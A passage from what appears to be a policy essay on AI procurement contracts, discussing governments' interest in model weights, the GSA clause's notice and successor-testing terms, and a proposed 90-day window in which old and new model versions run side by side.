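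The ruling could also make governments want the right to retrain. If the danger lies in the developer's control over the next version, an "any lawful use" clause offers little protection compared with a copy of the weights. A foreign ministry has even more reason to worry than the Pentagon, because it depends on a company that answers to another country's government. Handing over the weights would sacrifice most of the safeguards discussed so far. A developer can make a smaller concession by keeping the old version running while the customer tests the new one.

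The GSA clause already has elements of this. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer, and recommends that private companies ask for the same. A ministry licensing a model could also ask for these terms, along with a fixed period, say 90 days, in which both versions are available. In exchange, the developer could require a customer that retrains the model to report weakened refusals within seven days and to let an outside tester examine the new weights before the public uses them.
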